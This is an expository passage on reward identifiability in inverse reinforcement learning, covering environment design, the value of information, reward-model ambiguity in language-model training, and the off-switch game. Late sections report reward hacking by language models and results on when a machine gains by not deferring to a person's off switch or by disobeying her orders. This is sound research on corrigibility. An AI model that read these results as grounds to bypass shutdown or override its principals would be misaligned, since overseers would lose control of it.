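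| Mazes observed | Largest error |
|---|---|
| One, using the best maze and settings found | Above 5 |
| 25 chosen at random | 0.97 |
| 16 chosen greedily | 0.97 |
| 25 chosen greedily | 0.27 |

The random mazes seemed to stop helping, perhaps because they had already revealed everything typical mazes of that kind could. These figures measure the error of one reward the learner picked from the remaining set, not the size of that set. The agents also never made mistakes, and the learner saw what they would do from every square.

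### Choosing the next environment with a posterior

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this idea to a Bayesian learner that watches Boltzmann-rational people. Their rule selects the environment T that achieves

max over T of min over π of E[V*(R, T) − V(π, R, T)],

where V* is the best possible value under reward R, V(π, R, T) is the value of policy π, and the expectation is over the learner's posterior. In other words, the learner looks for the environment where its best policy would lose the most, on average, from not knowing the reward.

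If the self-driving car gives even odds to "hates jams" and "loves the view", its expected loss on an ordinary evening is zero, so it gains nothing by watching another ordinary evening. On the evening with the toll, it has an even chance of losing 5 whether it pays or not, for an expected loss of 2.5. Under the rule, it would therefore watch what the driver does at the toll.

In a maze example, a person walks to the nearest of three goal squares while avoiding lava. Watching the same maze repeatedly would reveal only the nearest goal. After watching the person in three mazes chosen by the rule, the learner had located all three goals and most of the lava.

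The rule is designed to ignore ambiguity that doesn't affect decisions. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the largest expected loss is zero, the average reward under the posterior gives an optimal policy in every available environment, even if the posterior is still wide. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which extends Bayesian methods to larger problems, likewise recommends using the posterior to gather data where uncertainty matters.

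### Two discount factors or two sets of dynamics

For entropy-maximising people, two environments can be enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) say in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a single environment leaves the reward ambiguous because each choice reflects a mixture of immediate reward and the value of what comes later. Changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities changes that mixture.

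In the two-state task, for example, the original and shaped rewards produce identical behaviour when γ = 0.9 but not when γ = 0.5. The table assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and the same argument holds for them.

| Behaviour | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in X, γ = 0.9 | 31% | 31% |
| Stays in Y, γ = 0.9 | 98% | 98% |
| Stays in X, γ = 0.5 | 50% | 99.6% |
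| Stays in Y, γ = 0.5 | 95% | 8% |

To go unnoticed under both discount factors, a change to the reward must be potential shaping under both, with a potential Φ for γ = 0.9 and a potential W for γ = 0.5. Shaping adds −0.1Φ(X) to staying in X in one case and −0.5W(X) in the other, so W(X) = 0.2Φ(X). Likewise, W(Y) = 0.2Φ(Y). For moving from X, the two changes agree only if

0.9Φ(Y) − Φ(X) = 0.5W(Y) − W(X) = 0.1Φ(Y) − 0.2Φ(X),

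which simplifies to Φ(X) = Φ(Y). Shaping with equal potentials adds the same constant to every reward, so that constant is all that remains unknown.

Cao and colleagues state the general condition for two environments with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and transition probabilities p₁ and p₂. They call the pair value-distinguishing if

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ p₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ p₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′) for every s and a

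is possible only when w₁ or w₂ is constant. Either no reward fits both policies, or the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

They checked this on a randomly generated task with 10 states and 5 actions. With only the exact policy for γ = 0.95, the learner found rewards that reproduced the behaviour but were wrong. When it also had the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

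An experimenter can't change how much a person discounts the future, but can get the same effect by stopping the task at random. If γ = 0.9 and the task has a 4 in 9 chance of stopping after each step, with no reward afterwards, the person should act as if γ were 0.5.

The environments also need to differ enough. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are close to having other solutions, small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the inferred reward. If the two discount factors are 0.9 and 0.89, a person with the original two-state reward leaves X 69% of the time under the lower factor, and a person with the shaped reward leaves 66% of the time. It then takes about 2,700 choices in X to move from even odds between the two rewards to 20 to 1. If the lower factor were 0.5, one or two choices would be enough.

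In some tasks, changing the discount factor doesn't help. On the drive home, the lane's lead for any γ is γ(v − 0.2j − 8 + 8γ). It depends on the driver's tastes only through v − 0.2j, which is 2 for both the driver who hates jams and the one who loves the view. The roadworks separate these two drivers by changing the 0.2.

### Checking whether the environments are enough

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with a calculation. For each action a, they write the block

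[I − γ₁P₁(a), I − γ₂P₂(a)],

where I is the identity matrix and P₁(a) and P₂(a) contain the transition probabilities in the two environments. They stack the blocks and compute the rank of the result, meaning its number of independent columns. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2N − 1, where N is the number of states. For the two-state task the rank is 3, as required.

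The matrix contains no behavioural data, so a designer can do this calculation before collecting any demonstrations. On a grid of 100 squares, changing either how often moves went astray or the discount factor was enough. But the designer needs accurate transition probabilities, because small errors can make the rank look higher than it is. Rolland and colleagues provide a safety margin for this.

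They also prove that some ambiguity remains however many demonstrators there are if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else in the task, including what people do. A driver who enjoys sunshine can't make the sun shine, so her choices may not show that she enjoys it.

In a simulated grid with changing winds, each demonstrator up to the fourth narrowed the set of possible rewards, and further ones added nothing. The reward remained ambiguous, but every reward that fitted the four demonstrators gave optimal policies under any other pattern of winds. The reward of a simulated firm deciding how much to invest was also ambiguous, with a rank of 552 when identifying it required 799. More demonstrations could not have identified this reward, but assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment) made it fully identifiable.

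A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. Suppose the two-state task ends after two steps. On the last step only immediate rewards matter, so the person's choices show that staying beats moving by 1 in X and by 2 in Y. With two steps left, staying in X is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and moving is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. From this difference of 0.1, the learner can work out that staying in Y gives 1 more than staying in X, so it now knows all four rewards up to a constant.

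Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this to work. The reward must not change over time, and the learner must know what the person gains at the end. The person must also be able to reach every state and divide their time between states in enough different ways.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Demonstrations and comparisons can also complement each other within one environment. Skalse and colleagues call two data sources incomparable if each can separate some pair of rewards that the other can't. They prove that two incomparable sources together leave less ambiguity than either alone, because the combined data separate every pair that either source separates. The theorem doesn't quantify the reduction, and the set of rewards indistinguishable from a particular person's reward may not shrink at all.

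Error-free choices between lotteries don't reveal the scale of the rewards. A Boltzmann-rational policy with known β does, but it leaves redistribution and any potential shaping undetected. If at least one choice in the task matters to the person, combining both kinds of evidence leaves only shaping with the same potential in every starting state and changes to the rewards for transitions that nobody can reach.

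Skalse and colleagues note that most data sources have similar kinds of ambiguity in a fixed environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the reward is still unidentifiable from a single environment in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, even though a person can actively help the machine learn it.

Changing the environment causes a further problem if rewards depend on outcomes. The driver's rewards of 1 for a clear motorway and −4 for a jammed one average zero when the chance of a jam is 20%, but −1.5 when it is 50%. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any data source that can't detect redistribution, the learned reward could give an action any average value in a new environment where that action's transition probabilities differ.

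Cao et al. and Rolland et al. avoid this problem by assuming that an action's reward stays the same when the probabilities of its outcomes change. Without that assumption, a learner that relies on behaviour can find the reward of each of an action's possible outcomes only if it has at least as many environments as there are outcomes.

### Posteriors over the rewards of language models

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) use Bayesian methods to infer what a language model's training has rewarded. They trained a model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and paired its answers with those of the original model. Their method treats each pair as a noisy preference for the trained model's answer. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, starts with a normal prior on the weights, and processes the data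 in rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

Bou and colleagues report that the posterior contracts over successive rounds, and they interpret this as a reduction in non-identifiability. Training the original model on the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as much as training it on the true reward, which is good evidence that the inferred reward works for that purpose. The contraction is much weaker evidence that the ambiguity has shrunk. Every round contains the same kind of data, so extra rounds can bring the posterior closer to its floor but can't lower the floor.

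Their measure of contraction, the log determinant of the covariance matrix, keeps falling as long as the data reduce uncertainty about any combination of weights, even if another combination stays as uncertain as it was under the prior.

Their approximation to the posterior can also hide a floor, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose two weights each have a prior variance of 1, and each observation measures only their sum, with noise of variance 1. The true variance of each weight never falls below 0.5, but the best approximation of this kind gives 1/(1 + n) after n observations, which is 0.01 after 99. An auditor could avoid both problems by checking which combinations of weights leave every predicted preference unchanged.

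*Learning from Failures* (2025) criticises earlier work on language models for treating all preference pairs equally. It builds failures into the learning objective and reports that this makes the reward more identifiable. Focusing on informative pairs can make better use of limited data, but it can't separate two rewards that predict the same answer to every question. Only the constraints that the method adds could separate them.

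### Why experiments may still not settle the reward

Many informative environments are impractical or unethical to create, such as a motorway accident staged to find out how much a driver fears one. Demonstrations also take people's time, so Kleine Buening and colleagues plan for only a handful of rounds. But the greedy learner needed 25 complete policies to learn the rewards in a small maze.

All these methods also assume that the learner knows how people turn rewards into behaviour. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't follow their idealised model. They show that their results still hold if other functions of the same general type replace the entropy bonus, but leave open whether those functions describe people any better.

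If the planner is completely unknown, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward function. We can treat a collection of environments as one large environment whose state includes which one the person is in. The person's behaviour across the collection is then a single policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies.

If the learner assumes the wrong planner, extra environments sometimes expose the mistake, because no reward fits all the data, but they can also make the learner certain of something false. Suppose the driver hates jams but follows her satellite navigation, which ignores traffic, so she takes the lane on 35% of evenings regardless of how likely a jam is. For a jam probability of q, the learner's model gives the lane a lead of 0.9v − 0.9 − 0.9q(j − 1). This lead is the same for every q only if j = 1, and the 35% then implies that v is about 0.31. With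 these values the model fits her behaviour perfectly at every level of traffic, so the learner concludes that she slightly enjoys jams and has no uncertainty left that might lead it to ask her.

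## When the remaining ambiguity changes the right action

A learner that has run every experiment it can may still have several candidate rewards. This matters only if they recommend different actions. Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a test. Let f(R) be the data that a person with reward R would produce, and let g(R) be whatever the designer wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

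f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

An application tolerates the ambiguity left by a given kind of data if it produces the same output for all the rewards in each equivalence class.

### What perfect information would be worth

The test gives a yes or a no, and takes no account of how likely each reward is. A Bayesian learner can also work out how much its uncertainty costs. The expected value of perfect information is the average improvement in its result if it could find out the true reward before acting:

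EVPI = E[max over a of Q(a, R)] − max over a of E[Q(a, R)].

Here Q(a, R) is the value of action a under reward R, and the expectation is over the learner's posterior. The first term is the expected value of taking the best action for each reward, and the second is the highest expected value of any single action.

For example, when the self-driving car can pay a toll to leave a jam and the two drivers are equally likely, the EVPI is 2.5, the expected loss worked out earlier. If the odds were 9 to 1 that the driver hates jams, the car would pay the toll, and perfect information would be worth only 0.5.

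The EVPI is the smallest average shortfall from the best value that any single action can achieve across the candidates. Since a shortfall is never negative, the EVPI is zero exactly when one action is optimal for every candidate with positive probability. Kleine Buening and colleagues maximise this quantity when they choose which environment to observe.

The table applies this to four situations, at even odds between the two drivers.

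| Situation | Best if she hates jams | Best if she loves the view | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | Lane | Lane | 0 |
| Roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 50% | Lane | Lane | 0 |
| A wider motorway never jams | Motorway | Lane | 0.45 |
| Toll to leave a jam | Pay | Stay | 2.5 |

During the roadworks, the driver's choices would show which candidate is right, but that wouldn't change what the car should do, because the lane is best either way. Once the motorway is wider, a driver who hates jams no longer has a reason to avoid it and gains 0.9 by taking it, while one who loves the view loses 0.9.

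The amount of remaining uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to its importance. On an ordinary evening, the car has one bit of uncertainty and an EVPI of zero. Suppose instead that an action is worth 1 with probability 99% and −50 with probability 1%, and that doing nothing is worth zero. The uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, but the EVPI is 0.5, half of what the action gains when it goes well.

### When the machine does the same task as the person

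In an unchanged environment, most kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues show this by comparing the reward changes that each kind of data leaves undetected with the reward changes that preserve the best actions. Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling all preserve the best actions.

Noiseless comparisons are the exception because they reveal only the order of the outcomes, and the best action may also depend on how far apart the outcomes are. In Knox and colleagues' example, a risky action has equal chances of winning and of losing 10. It averages −0.5 if a win is worth 9 and 0.5 if a win is worth 11, while the safe action is worth zero. If those two values for a win are equally likely, the EVPI is 0.25, and further error-free comparisons of the three outcomes would never reduce it.

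Whether the remaining ambiguity leaves the right action unchanged also depends on having a correct model of the person. As in the gym example, the behavior of someone who discounts hyperbolically can leave the best advice undetermined even if the environment stays the same.

A machine may also need to know more than which policy is best, because reinforcement learning often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal, and then it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect ones. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person's behaviour determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where they act if they are Boltzmann-rational or entropy-maximising, but almost never if they are optimal.

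In the two-state task, the optimal policy moves from X to Y and stays there. The same policy is optimal under another reward that gives −1,000 for staying in X, −0.01 for moving from Y, and zero for the other two steps. But a machine that starts in X might be unable to find that policy and have to choose between staying in X forever and moving at every step. Under the original reward, staying is worth 10 and constant movement is worth nothing. Under the other, staying is worth −10,000 and constant movement loses almost nothing. A learner that had seen only optimal behaviour would not know which of these two policies to avoid.

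### When the environment changes

Designers often train a machine in a simulator and use it in the real world, where actions have slightly different effects. A machine may also have abilities that the person it learned from lacked. Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem, mentioned in the previous section, applies to both cases.

Let p₁ be the transition probabilities where the learner collected its data, and p₂ those where it will act. Choose any number L(s, a) for each action in each state. For any true reward R₁, there is another reward R₂ that differs from it only by redistribution under p₁ and satisfies

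E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = L(s, a) under p₂

for every action whose transition probabilities have changed. Data that can't detect redistribution fit both rewards equally well.

The proof needs only two equations for each action. Suppose the driver gets an extra reward x on finding the motorway clear and y on finding it jammed. This has no effect on ordinary evenings if its expected value is zero, so 0.8x + 0.2y = 0. It must also add L to the value of the motorway during the roadworks, so 0.5x + 0.5y = L. Because the two sets of probabilities differ, these equations have a solution for any L. For L = 6, the solution is x = −4 and y = 16, and the driver who hates jams would then do better on the motorway during the roadworks.

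*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* strengthens this by showing that if the transition probabilities change at all, even in a single state, every equivalence class contains rewards that are as far apart as possible in the new environment. The paper illustrates this with a robot on a slippery grid, where a move to the right leads straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each outcome, while another might give −1 for going straight and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so both make the robot go right. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, going right is a mistake under the second reward because it earns −1.

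These theorems only concern what is possible. When the environment changes less, it takes more extreme rewards to produce the same change in value. If the chance of a jam rose from 20% to only 21%, adding 6 to the value of the motorway would require a reward of −120 for finding it clear and 480 for finding it jammed. A prior that favours moderate rewards would make such rewards very unlikely, so they could have little effect on the EVPI.

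Both results also require rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, there is no reward to redistribute across next states, and the theorems no longer apply. Skalse and colleagues note that a modeller can always rewrite a task to use this simpler kind of reward by adding states, but the learner may have no data about those states. Using the simpler reward without adding them assumes that the person doesn't care how an action turns out, beyond what the listed states record.

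Even then, a change of environment can make the ambiguity matter. The driver who hates jams and the one who loves the view have rewards that depend only on where they are, yet they still disagree about the wider motorway. This happens because potential shaping leaves optimal policies unchanged only if the potentials are averaged with the right transition probabilities and discounted at the right rate. In the two-state task with γ = 0.5, an agent in Y should still stay there under the original reward, but under the shaped reward it should leave Y and then remain in X. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that any change in the discount factor creates this problem for some pair of rewards, unless actions don't affect what happens next.

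### Predicting choices without knowing the payoffs

Economists apply nearly the same test when they predict how people would respond to a new policy. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) calls such a prediction a counterfactual and counts it as identified when every model that fits the data yields the same prediction, even if the data don't determine people's payoffs.

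In their setting, as with potential shaping, the data leave one number undetermined for each state. The table lists what they and earlier economists found about different changes.

| Change | Do all payoffs that fit the data predict the same choices? |
|---|---|
| Adding amounts fixed in advance to the payoffs | Yes |
| Removing an action and leaving the other transitions alone | Yes |
| Multiplying the payoffs of some actions by a percentage | No |
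| Changing the transition probabilities | Only under restrictive conditions |
| Adding an action | Only if its payoffs and transitions are suitable combinations of existing ones |

Two reward functions that fit the same choices differ by a shaping term, which depends only on the potentials, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Adding the same known reward to both functions or removing an action leaves this difference unchanged, so it still doesn't affect behaviour. If the transition probabilities change, the difference is no longer a shaping term and can affect behaviour.

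For example, a charge of 2 for using the lane would reduce its lead from 1.08 to −0.92 for both drivers. Each would then take the lane on about 28% of evenings, and the car could switch to the motorway without asking which driver it has. The toll to leave a jam is different because it adds an action. That action's payoff is −5 whatever the driver thinks of jams, so it isn't a combination of the existing payoffs.

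The result about removing an action depends on the driver making mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational driver with three routes sometimes takes the worse ones, and how often she takes each route shows how she ranks them all. If an optimal driver always takes the lane, her choices don't show which other route she would take if the lane closed.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested these ideas on data about American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero, because the choices alone could not determine them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated these costs from land resale prices, and their test rejected the zeros. The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But when the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a fertiliser tax, they predicted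 different responses, some in opposite directions. An analyst who checked only the prediction about crop returns would have missed this disagreement.

They found a similar problem in a simulated market that firms can enter and leave. Setting firms' fixed costs to zero makes operating look more profitable, so the estimated cost of entry has to rise to explain why more firms don't enter. A subsidy that covers a percentage of that cost then looks more generous than it is, and the model overestimates how often firms would enter and leave.

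*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that setting one option's payoffs to zero is harmless in a static model but not in a dynamic one. The same applies to a machine that uses a normalised reward. The logarithmic rule described earlier gives the driver a reward of zero for being in a jam. A car that used this rule would never pay the toll, and it would calculate an EVPI of zero because it has only one candidate reward function left.

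A more cautious analyst can report a range of possible outcomes. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues derive bounds on outcomes that the data do not fully determine, and show how mild assumptions can narrow them. If every reward that remains possible favours the same action, the machine can act without knowing which one is true.

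Knowing what people would do does not always reveal how much they would gain. Suppose a policy doubled every payoff. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues show that the data determine people's new choices but not their gain in welfare, which depends on the unknown level of the original payoffs. A machine could therefore know how people would respond to the policy and still be unable to judge whether it was worth its cost.

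All of these positive results assume a correct model of the person and the environment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a reward that reproduces current trips may not support credible predictions about a toll or a road closure. This is compatible with the table, because a real closure does more than remove an action. It also changes the traffic on other roads, and therefore the transition probabilities. A flexible reward can also absorb errors in the data or routes that were never available to the traveller. The review finds that there is still limited evidence from actual interventions and from applying a learned model to a different road network.

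### Adding up several people's rewards

An unknown reward scale doesn't change which action is best for one person, but it prevents the AI from weighing that person's reward against someone else's.

Suppose the driver shares the car with a colleague. When the choice is hers alone, she takes the lane on 75% of evenings, which corresponds to a lead of 1.08 for the lane if β = 1. The colleague takes the motorway on 88% of evenings, which corresponds to a lead of 2 for the motorway if β = 1. If both have β = 1, the motorway has the higher total by 0.92. But if the driver has β = 0.25, her choices are less reliable and the same behaviour implies a lead of 4.32, so the lane has the higher total by 2.32. If these two values of the driver's β are equally likely, the lane is better by 0.70 on average and the EVPI is 0.46. Watching either person for longer on this journey would not reduce the EVPI.

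Only the unknown scales of people's rewards change how much each person counts. Shaping and redistribution don't cause this problem when the environment stays the same. Shaping each person's reward and then adding the rewards together has the same effect as shaping the total, which leaves the best joint policy unchanged.

A designer could rescale everyone's rewards to the same range. This gives a definite answer, but it assumes that the gap between each person's best and worst outcomes matters equally. Someone who barely cares about the route would then have as much influence as someone who dreads one of the roads. The assumption is normative, and nobody can check it against the choices people make for themselves.

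The scale can matter for one person too, if the machine weighs that person's reward against something measured in other units, such as the time the driver spends answering a question. Without a common scale for her time and her dislike of jams, the car can't determine whether an EVPI of 2.5 justifies interrupting her. An EVPI of zero never does, because it is zero on any scale.

### An off switch

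The simplest example of an ambiguity that can change the right action is a constant reward. Suppose a task never ends and γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a reward of −1 at every step is worth −10. Under either reward, all policies are equally good, so behaviour within the task can't show which reward is correct.

The same problem arises when people do have preferences within the task. Suppose someone is in a room with a radio that is always on and has two stations. She might give the better station a reward of 1 per step and the other 0, or she might give them −1 and −2. In both cases the better station is worth 1 more, so with β = 1 she chooses it 73% of the time. A machine that controls the radio can learn from her choices which station to play, but not whether she would prefer silence.

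The two rewards differ by potential shaping. Giving every state a potential of 20 changes each reward by 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, which turns the first set of rewards into the second. This works only if the task never ends, because the potential must be zero in any state where a task ends.

Suppose the machine also has an off switch that ends the task, with a value of zero. It must choose once between switching the radio off and playing the better station forever. Continuing is worth 10 or −10 with equal probability, so both options have a mean value of zero. A machine that knew which value was correct would get 10 half the time and zero the other half, for an average of 5. Perfect information is therefore worth 5, but it was worth nothing without the switch.

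The learner's beliefs are the same in both cases, but adding the switch as an action means that an ambiguity that affected no earlier choice now determines whether the machine should operate at all. In economists' terms, the switch isn't a suitable combination of the old actions, so earlier choices don't predict whether people would use it.

Watching people choose whether to stop would resolve the ambiguity. If the listener faces the same once-and-for-all choice, again with β = 1, she keeps the radio on with probability 99.995% when it is worth 10 to her, and switches it off with the same probability when it is worth −10. Seeing her choose once would move a learner from even odds to about 22,000 to 1. If her choices were much noisier, with β = 0.1, three identical choices would still give odds of 20 to 1.

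Kang presents a more general result from econometrics. If the learner knows the reward of one action in every state, it can identify all the other rewards from the behaviour of an entropy-maximising person. The action with the known reward can be an option to stop, if that option has a known value and is available in every state. In the classic study of when to replace bus engines, it is replacing the engine.

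However, stopping must have the same consequences for the person's choice as for the machine's. When the listener turns off her radio, she shows how she compares it with silence, but not how she would feel about losing a machine that also runs her heating. If turning off the machine has other consequences, switching it off no longer has a value of zero on the scale the learner has inferred, and the learner also needs evidence about those consequences.

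The off switch therefore gives the machine a strong reason to seek information, but that reason disappears once the machine has seen enough people decide whether to stop it. Letting a person control the switch may or may not provide that information, depending on what the person knows.

### Reward models on unfamiliar answers

A version of the same problem affects the reward models used to train language models. Developers fit a reward model to comparisons between answers, then use it to score answers that nobody has compared. Several reward functions can agree on the compared answers but disagree on the others.

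Reward models that learn from the same data can give the same answer different scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared a fixed base, the small language model Gemma-2B-IT, and differed only in a final layer trained separately for each. They scored answers from four parts of RewardBench, a collection of answers with human preferences. The variance of the ten scores for each answer ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in each part.

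These figures don't show how often the models would select different answers, because some of the variance may come from a constant that can be added to all of a prompt's rewards without changing the comparisons. A more useful measure for choosing between answers would be the value lost when one model selects the answer and another is right.

The training process may also add to the variance. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that randomness in training can make two predictive models disagree even when they learn from the same data, which leaves it unclear which action is best. More data might remove some of this disagreement, so not all of it is evidence of uncertainty that will always remain. Agreement can also be misleading, because ten models with the same base rely on the same features and may all miss a candidate reward function that favors a different action.

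*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that the best reward models match 94% of the annotated preferences on RewardBench and 84% on its successor, RewardBench 2. Yet even reward models with high benchmark scores give different scores to equally good answers, and a language model in training can learn to exploit those differences. A single choice between equally good answers does no harm, but repeating it millions of times in training pushes the language model further towards whatever feature earned the extra score.

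According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high score usually goes with real quality early in training, but superficial features increasingly determine the score as the answers become less like those in the comparison data.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of how this happens. It writes the learned reward as

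r = αq + (1 − α)s,

where q is the true acceptability of an answer, s is a feature that people's preferences happened to reward, and α is between 0 and 1. If q and s are related differently once the system is in use, maximising r can make the answers less acceptable.

Suppose that in every training comparison, one answer is both accurate (q = 1) and confident (s = 1), and the other is neither (q = s = 0). The difference in reward is 1 for every value of α, so even unlimited comparisons of this kind cannot identify α. Later the system must choose between a confident answer with q = 0.2 and s = 1, and a hesitant one with q = 0.9 and s = 0. The hesitant answer is better by 0.7 if only accuracy matters, and the confident one is better by 1 if only confidence matters. A learner that considers these two possibilities equally likely would choose the confident answer, and finding out which is true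 before choosing would raise its expected reward by 0.35.

According to *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), when a real system's reward is underspecified, the training data and the model's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others) determine which behaviour earns a reward. These biases act like the conditional prior of a Bayesian learner, but nobody chose them to reflect what people want. The paper describes rubrics as one response, in which developers list the properties they want, score each answer on every property and combine the scores. A rubric that scored accuracy and confidence separately would remove the ambiguity in the example, but its author would have to decide how much each should count.

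## Why deference needs uncertainty that a person can resolve

In the radio example, learning whether the listener would prefer silence was worth 5 to the machine. Letting her control the off switch brings that gain only if her decision depends on which reward is true. The off-switch game makes this condition precise.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that is considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her either to allow it, which yields U, or to switch the machine off, which yields 0. Both receive the same payoff because the machine aims to do what is best for her.

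Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U) U]. Without waiting, the machine can get the better of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0).

A rational person lets the action go ahead exactly when U is positive, so waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. The incentive becomes

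Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

which is never negative. It is strictly positive if the machine thinks that U could be above or below zero. Even a machine that is almost sure its action is good does best to wait, since waiting is free and she would stop only a bad action. The formula is the expected value of perfect information for a choice between acting and stopping. Deferring to a rational person who knows U is a way of getting that information.

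### How learning and human error weaken the incentive

Suppose the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The table shows the incentive to defer to a rational person and to a Boltzmann-rational one, who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βU)).

| Mean | Standard deviation | Incentive, rational person | Incentive, β = 1 | Deferring pays if β is above |
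|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.083 | −0.125 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.23 | 8 |

As a machine gradually learns that its action is good, it moves down the table. With a rational person, its incentive to defer falls to about a hundredth of the original value but never becomes negative. But if asking her reduced utility by 0.05, the machine would ask in the first two rows and not in the third.

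For a fallible person, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is what her judgement adds, and the second is what the machine would lose if she overruled it at random. In the middle row with β = 1, the terms are 0.178 and 0.303, so the machine does better by acting without her.

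The last column follows from the rule that deferring is worthwhile exactly when β exceeds 2|μ|/σ². If μ is positive, the machine's belief makes U = x more likely than U = −x by a factor of exp(2μx/σ²). Her decision to stop is more likely if U = −x than if U = x, by a factor of exp(βx). The machine should obey that decision only if the second factor is larger. As σ shrinks, she has to be more reliable. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, β would have to exceed 200.

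A machine should not always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants. The extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

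*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the machine learns U from the person's choices. If she is rational, the machine always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what she wants. A machine built around a single normalised reward does not model this uncertainty.

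### Obeying orders

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives an order in each round, learns from it, and then decides whether to follow it. Suppose our driver tells her car which road to take each evening, and orders the lane 75% of the time. The car's model treats her other orders as mistakes. Once the car has learned that the lane is better by 1.08, it takes the lane every evening. It disobeys a quarter of her orders and gains an average of 0.27 more per evening than a car that always obeys.

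Milli and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. The best possible machine obeys every order only if the person is rational. With a fallible person, a machine that learns the true reward eventually follows her orders only when they are optimal. The car doesn't need to know the whole reward for this to happen, because the lane is the best choice under every reward that fits her behaviour.

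In further simulations, the machine had ten possible actions per round, and ten features determined each action's value. The features and the person's weights came from normal distributions, and her noise was equivalent to β = 0.5. As the machine learned, it followed fewer orders and its advantage over blind obedience grew. With noisier people, it learned more slowly but eventually had more to gain by disobeying.

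### When her decision carries no information

Suppose instead that the person lets the action go ahead with the same probability q whatever U is. Then E[π(U) U] = q E[U], and

Δ = q E[U] − max(E[U], 0) ≤ 0.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a machine that treats the person as an ordinary part of its environment, so her pressing the off switch gives it no information about whether its action is good. They argue that, however uncertain this machine is, deferring to her never beats the better of acting and stopping. Deferring risks an unnecessary shutdown if the action is good on average, and risks letting the action happen if it is bad on average.

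The same proof applies to partial identifiability. Once the machine has identified the right equivalence class, the remaining candidate reward functions all predict the same observations. If those observations include the person's decisions about the off switch, she is equally likely to press it under every remaining candidate. Her decision is then independent of which candidate is correct, so by the proof the machine cannot gain by deferring.

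With no more information to come, the machine behaves as if it were certain of the average reward,

R̄ = Σ P(R | C) R,

where the sum runs over the rewards in class C. If the transition probabilities are known, the expected value of any policy is its value under R̄, so the best policy for R̄ is also the best for the uncertain machine. A participant in the online discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* likewise notes that uncertainty about utility makes a difference only while there is still something to learn about it.

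Two cases with the same uncertainty about U show the difference. In both, U is 10 or −10 with equal probability.

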